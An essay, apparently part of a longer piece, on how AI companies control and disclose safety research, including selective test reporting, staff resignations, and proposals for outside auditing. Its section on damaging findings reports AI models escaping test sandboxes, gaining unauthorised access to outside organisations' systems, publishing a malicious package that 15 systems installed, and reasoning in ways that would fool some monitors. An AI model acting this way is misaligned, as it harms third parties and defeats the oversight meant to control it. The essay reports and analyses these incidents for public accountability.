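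Matching a model's performance doesn't make the knowledge behind it public, though. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People can run and adapt these models but cannot learn from the releases exactly how to make one. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model with the data and training code. The consortium had used public supercomputers, so no company had a reason to withhold anything.

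Leaks between companies are also of limited use to the people Ziman worried about. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic brings techniques that help Anthropic, not a court or a campaign group. Outsiders with access to Gemini can repeat some of the research that Google suppresses, such as comparisons with other models, but not studies that needed its unreleased models or internal records. A researcher who knows the result of such a study has little reason to publish it after changing jobs, and may have signed a contract that forbids it.

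## What companies publish about safety

Ziman expected experts who work for companies to tell the truth but not all of it. In AI, these omissions would matter most in findings about how systems fail or cause harm and how well safeguards work. Companies hold most of this evidence, while regulators, courts and customers have to decide how much to rely on what the companies release.

### Which safety topics companies write about

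Company papers on safety deal mostly with models before their release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. The researchers selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and sorted them into eight subjects with help from a language model. Each institution got credit for a joint paper in proportion to its number of authors.

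Safety was the subject of 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The companies concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing, most of which happens before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities. A separate search for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. No paper in either group covered addiction to chatbots or users' relationships with them, although the chatbot company Character.ai was facing lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its bots.

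Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of the gap, because no firm wants to advertise evidence that its product is biased or manipulative. Their figures only partly support this. Relative to their total output, universities wrote nearly three times as much as companies about misinformation and two and a half times as much about medicine. But companies wrote twice as much as universities about accuracy, a category that includes coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This pattern looks more like commissioned research than concealment, because companies have good reason to study hallucinations, which are embarrassing but also put customers off.

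Some of the gap may have more ordinary causes. For instance, several of the universities have medical schools. The count also leaves out system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model, which contain much of the companies' safety reporting.

A count of topics, like a count of papers, does not show whether missing studies were suppressed or never carried out. Many safety researchers choose to study future catastrophes because those worry them most, and Strauss and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation. University researchers also publish little about harms in use, though they usually don't need a company's approval. They lack the records of what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Companies' control of those records may therefore limit public knowledge more than their control of papers does.

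### How a true report can mislead

A hypothetical example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a safe model passes one kind of test 90% of the time and an unsafe model passes it 50% of the time. Before seeing any results, an outsider thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

In the first case, the company runs one test and reports the result whatever it is. Out of 1,000 safe models and 1,000 unsafe ones, 900 safe and 500 unsafe models would pass. A reported pass therefore raises the probability of safety to 900 out of 1,400, or 64%.

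Now suppose the company runs three independent tests and, if the model passes any of them, announces only that it passed one. A safe model fails all three once in 1,000 times, and an unsafe model does so once in eight. Out of 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe models, 999 safe ones and 875 unsafe ones would get the same announcement. The probability that a model with this announcement is safe is therefore 999 out of 1,874, or 53%, which is barely above the even odds the outsider started with.

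The announcement is true in both cases. But an outsider who assumes there was only one test will put the probability at 64% when the evidence supports 53%. If the full record were published, three passes would justify 85%, while one pass and two failures would justify only 7%. The outsider needs to know how many tests the company ran, and checking the published test again would not reveal that, just as re-examining the three solvent studies would not reveal the fourth.

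Real tests overlap, so a model that fails one is likely to fail similar ones, and a company has fewer chances to pick a favourable result. The arithmetic also does not show that any company picks results this way.

### Damaging findings that companies publish

In the summer of 2026, AI companies published some findings that reflected badly on them. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

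In all four incidents, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had misread or disregarded evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

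Some of the admissions were about Anthropic's own safeguards. Its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. Newer monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors would have caught it. In a simulated version of one task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

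Anthropic had reasons to publish. It had notified the affected organisations, so it could not count on the incidents staying private. It also used the findings to argue publicly for pacing the development of frontier AI. But neither motive required it to reveal that some of its monitors would have failed, and that disclosure is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies release only what suits them.

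Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account of the incidents. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can compare the model's reasoning with the company's interpretation of it. The affected organisations can look at their own records. Outsiders cannot easily check that there were only four incidents, because that conclusion is based on a search of roughly 481 million internal transcripts. They also cannot repeat the experiments on the internal research model involved in one of the incidents.

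Anthropic's first count of incidents was wrong because its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and through them identified the fourth incident. The omission was unintentional, and preparing for an outside inspection helped Anthropic correct its July account.

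Anthropic also reports regularly on misuse of its released models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations, and follows three such reports in 2025. These reports fill some of the gap in research on harms from models in use. They are less awkward for the company than the incident report, because the wrongdoers are users whom Anthropic stopped. Strauss and colleagues had already complained that company disclosures dwell on malicious users and ignore the harm that ordinary, profitable use can do.

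A study from January 2026 is a better counterexample because it reported harm done by a company's own product. According to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a piece critical of AI companies, researchers at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found thousands of interactions a day that distorted people's perception of reality. Ziman's expectation holds only in a weaker form, in which companies publish some bad news and outsiders cannot tell how much they withhold.

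### Insiders who leave and insiders who stay

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought too dangerous as its models became more capable. He praised his former colleagues but said the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

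OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. This supports the reply, although a company working by trial and error could also catch a failing model before launch.

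Robinson complained of carelessness, which is weak evidence of concealment. He could believe that the company behind the 12 reports was taking too many risks without thinking that anything in them was false or that a result was missing. Still, Ziman included unspoken doubts in "the whole truth". If Robinson already had these doubts while he was working on the reports, their readers would have wanted to know.

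Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made a more direct accusation, telling Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one person's account, but it concerns safety research specifically, whereas DeepMind's embargo applied to papers with commercial value. Companies write a good deal about safety, but if he is right, a large number of papers on a topic doesn't prove that researchers can say what they like about it.

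Staff sometimes voice concerns publicly while still employed. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key employees who were staying publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Ziman's account does not lead us to expect this. An employer that tolerates such statements is not silencing doubt in general, though it may still forbid staff to reveal a particular test result.

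The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped to create modern AI, thinks safety-minded staff should leave the companies. In an essay for Transformer that October, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon on the fatalism of colleagues who expected the race to continue whatever they did and so kept quiet. Bengio could have benefited if staff left, because LawZero, the non-profit AI laboratory he founded, was looking for people to hire.

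He admitted that there were real reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. For example, only people with access to the transcripts could have found Anthropic's fourth incident. If those most worried about safety leave, the companies may lose the staff most likely to argue for publishing bad results. But a researcher who stays can tell the public only what the employer allows, or take a personal risk by saying more.

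Joe Benton announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he was moving to METR, which was about to investigate Anthropic. A former employee knows where to look and what to ask for, but the courts Ziman describes would want to know whether an expert witness still had friends or shares at the company.

### Google's responsibility team

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation as part of a reorganisation in early September. The move would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside the company feared that it would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's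 *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a fear that the team would lose access.

These fears were about finding risks, not publishing them, so the move is not proof that Google had restricted what the team could publish. The new arrangement does create the conditions that Kokotajlo complained of at OpenAI, since people who look for faults in the company's models would belong to the same organisation as people who argue its case to governments. One way to test whether this matters would be to compare the team's output before and after September 2026, including any papers it submitted for approval but never published.

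### Who could check

Ziman had academics in mind as independent experts. This works well for a solvent, because a university chemist can buy some and repeat the company's studies. But nobody can buy an unreleased AI model or the records of other people's conversations with a chatbot, so the most independent AI experts tend to have the least to examine.

| Who checks | What they could reveal | Whose permission they need |
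|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Faults in models that the public can use or download | Usually nobody's to publish; the company's to see unreleased models or user records |
| Government testers | Dangerous abilities and behaviour, including with safeguards switched off | The developer's, unless a law compels access |
| Researchers with data on deployed systems | How often ordinary use does harm, and to whom | The company's, unless a regulator can order access |
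| Evaluators inside companies | Failed tests, internal records and the views of staff | The company's to enter, and possibly to publish |

The directors of Stanford HAI want universities to continue the open research that companies are retreating from. Academics could see more of companies' work by collaborating with them, but Strauss and colleagues say that such partnerships typically limit access tightly and that the company must approve what the academics publish. An academic who accepts those terms is a post-academic scientist in Ziman's sense.

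Governments can get more access to models without giving up the right to speak publicly about them. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its cyber safeguards. Ordinary customers don't get a version like that, so the institute depends on developers to supply one. A government is not disinterested either, especially if it hopes to attract AI companies, but its interests differ from the developer's, and Ziman thought differing interests help to cancel one another out.

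Neither kind of testing shows what happens when millions of people use a model. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose that companies running high-risk systems provide privacy-protected records through a secure connection. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Researchers could then measure, for example, whether a chatbot tuned to hold people's attention encourages addictive use. Companies would need some protection from lawsuits, or they would have a strong reason to record less.

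Their comparison with banking points to a weakness. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the US government but cannot legally reveal that a report exists. A similar system for AI would inform regulators but not the charities and campaign groups that Ziman worried about, unless academics could publish what they found in their samples.

Evaluators inside a company could see the most. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Such evaluators would come closest to Ziman's disinterested expert if they could publish an unfavourable conclusion without the company's approval and did not depend on the company for their next contract.

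All of these arrangements would be stronger if companies had less choice about what to disclose. In October 2026 more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international AI regulator and for companies' AI breaches to be made public, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. A duty to report breaches would cover incidents like Anthropic's, but not the two unreported tests in the invented example. To cover those tests, companies would have to register each safety test before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials, and then publish every result. Someone with access to a company's computers would still have to check that it ran no unregistered tests.
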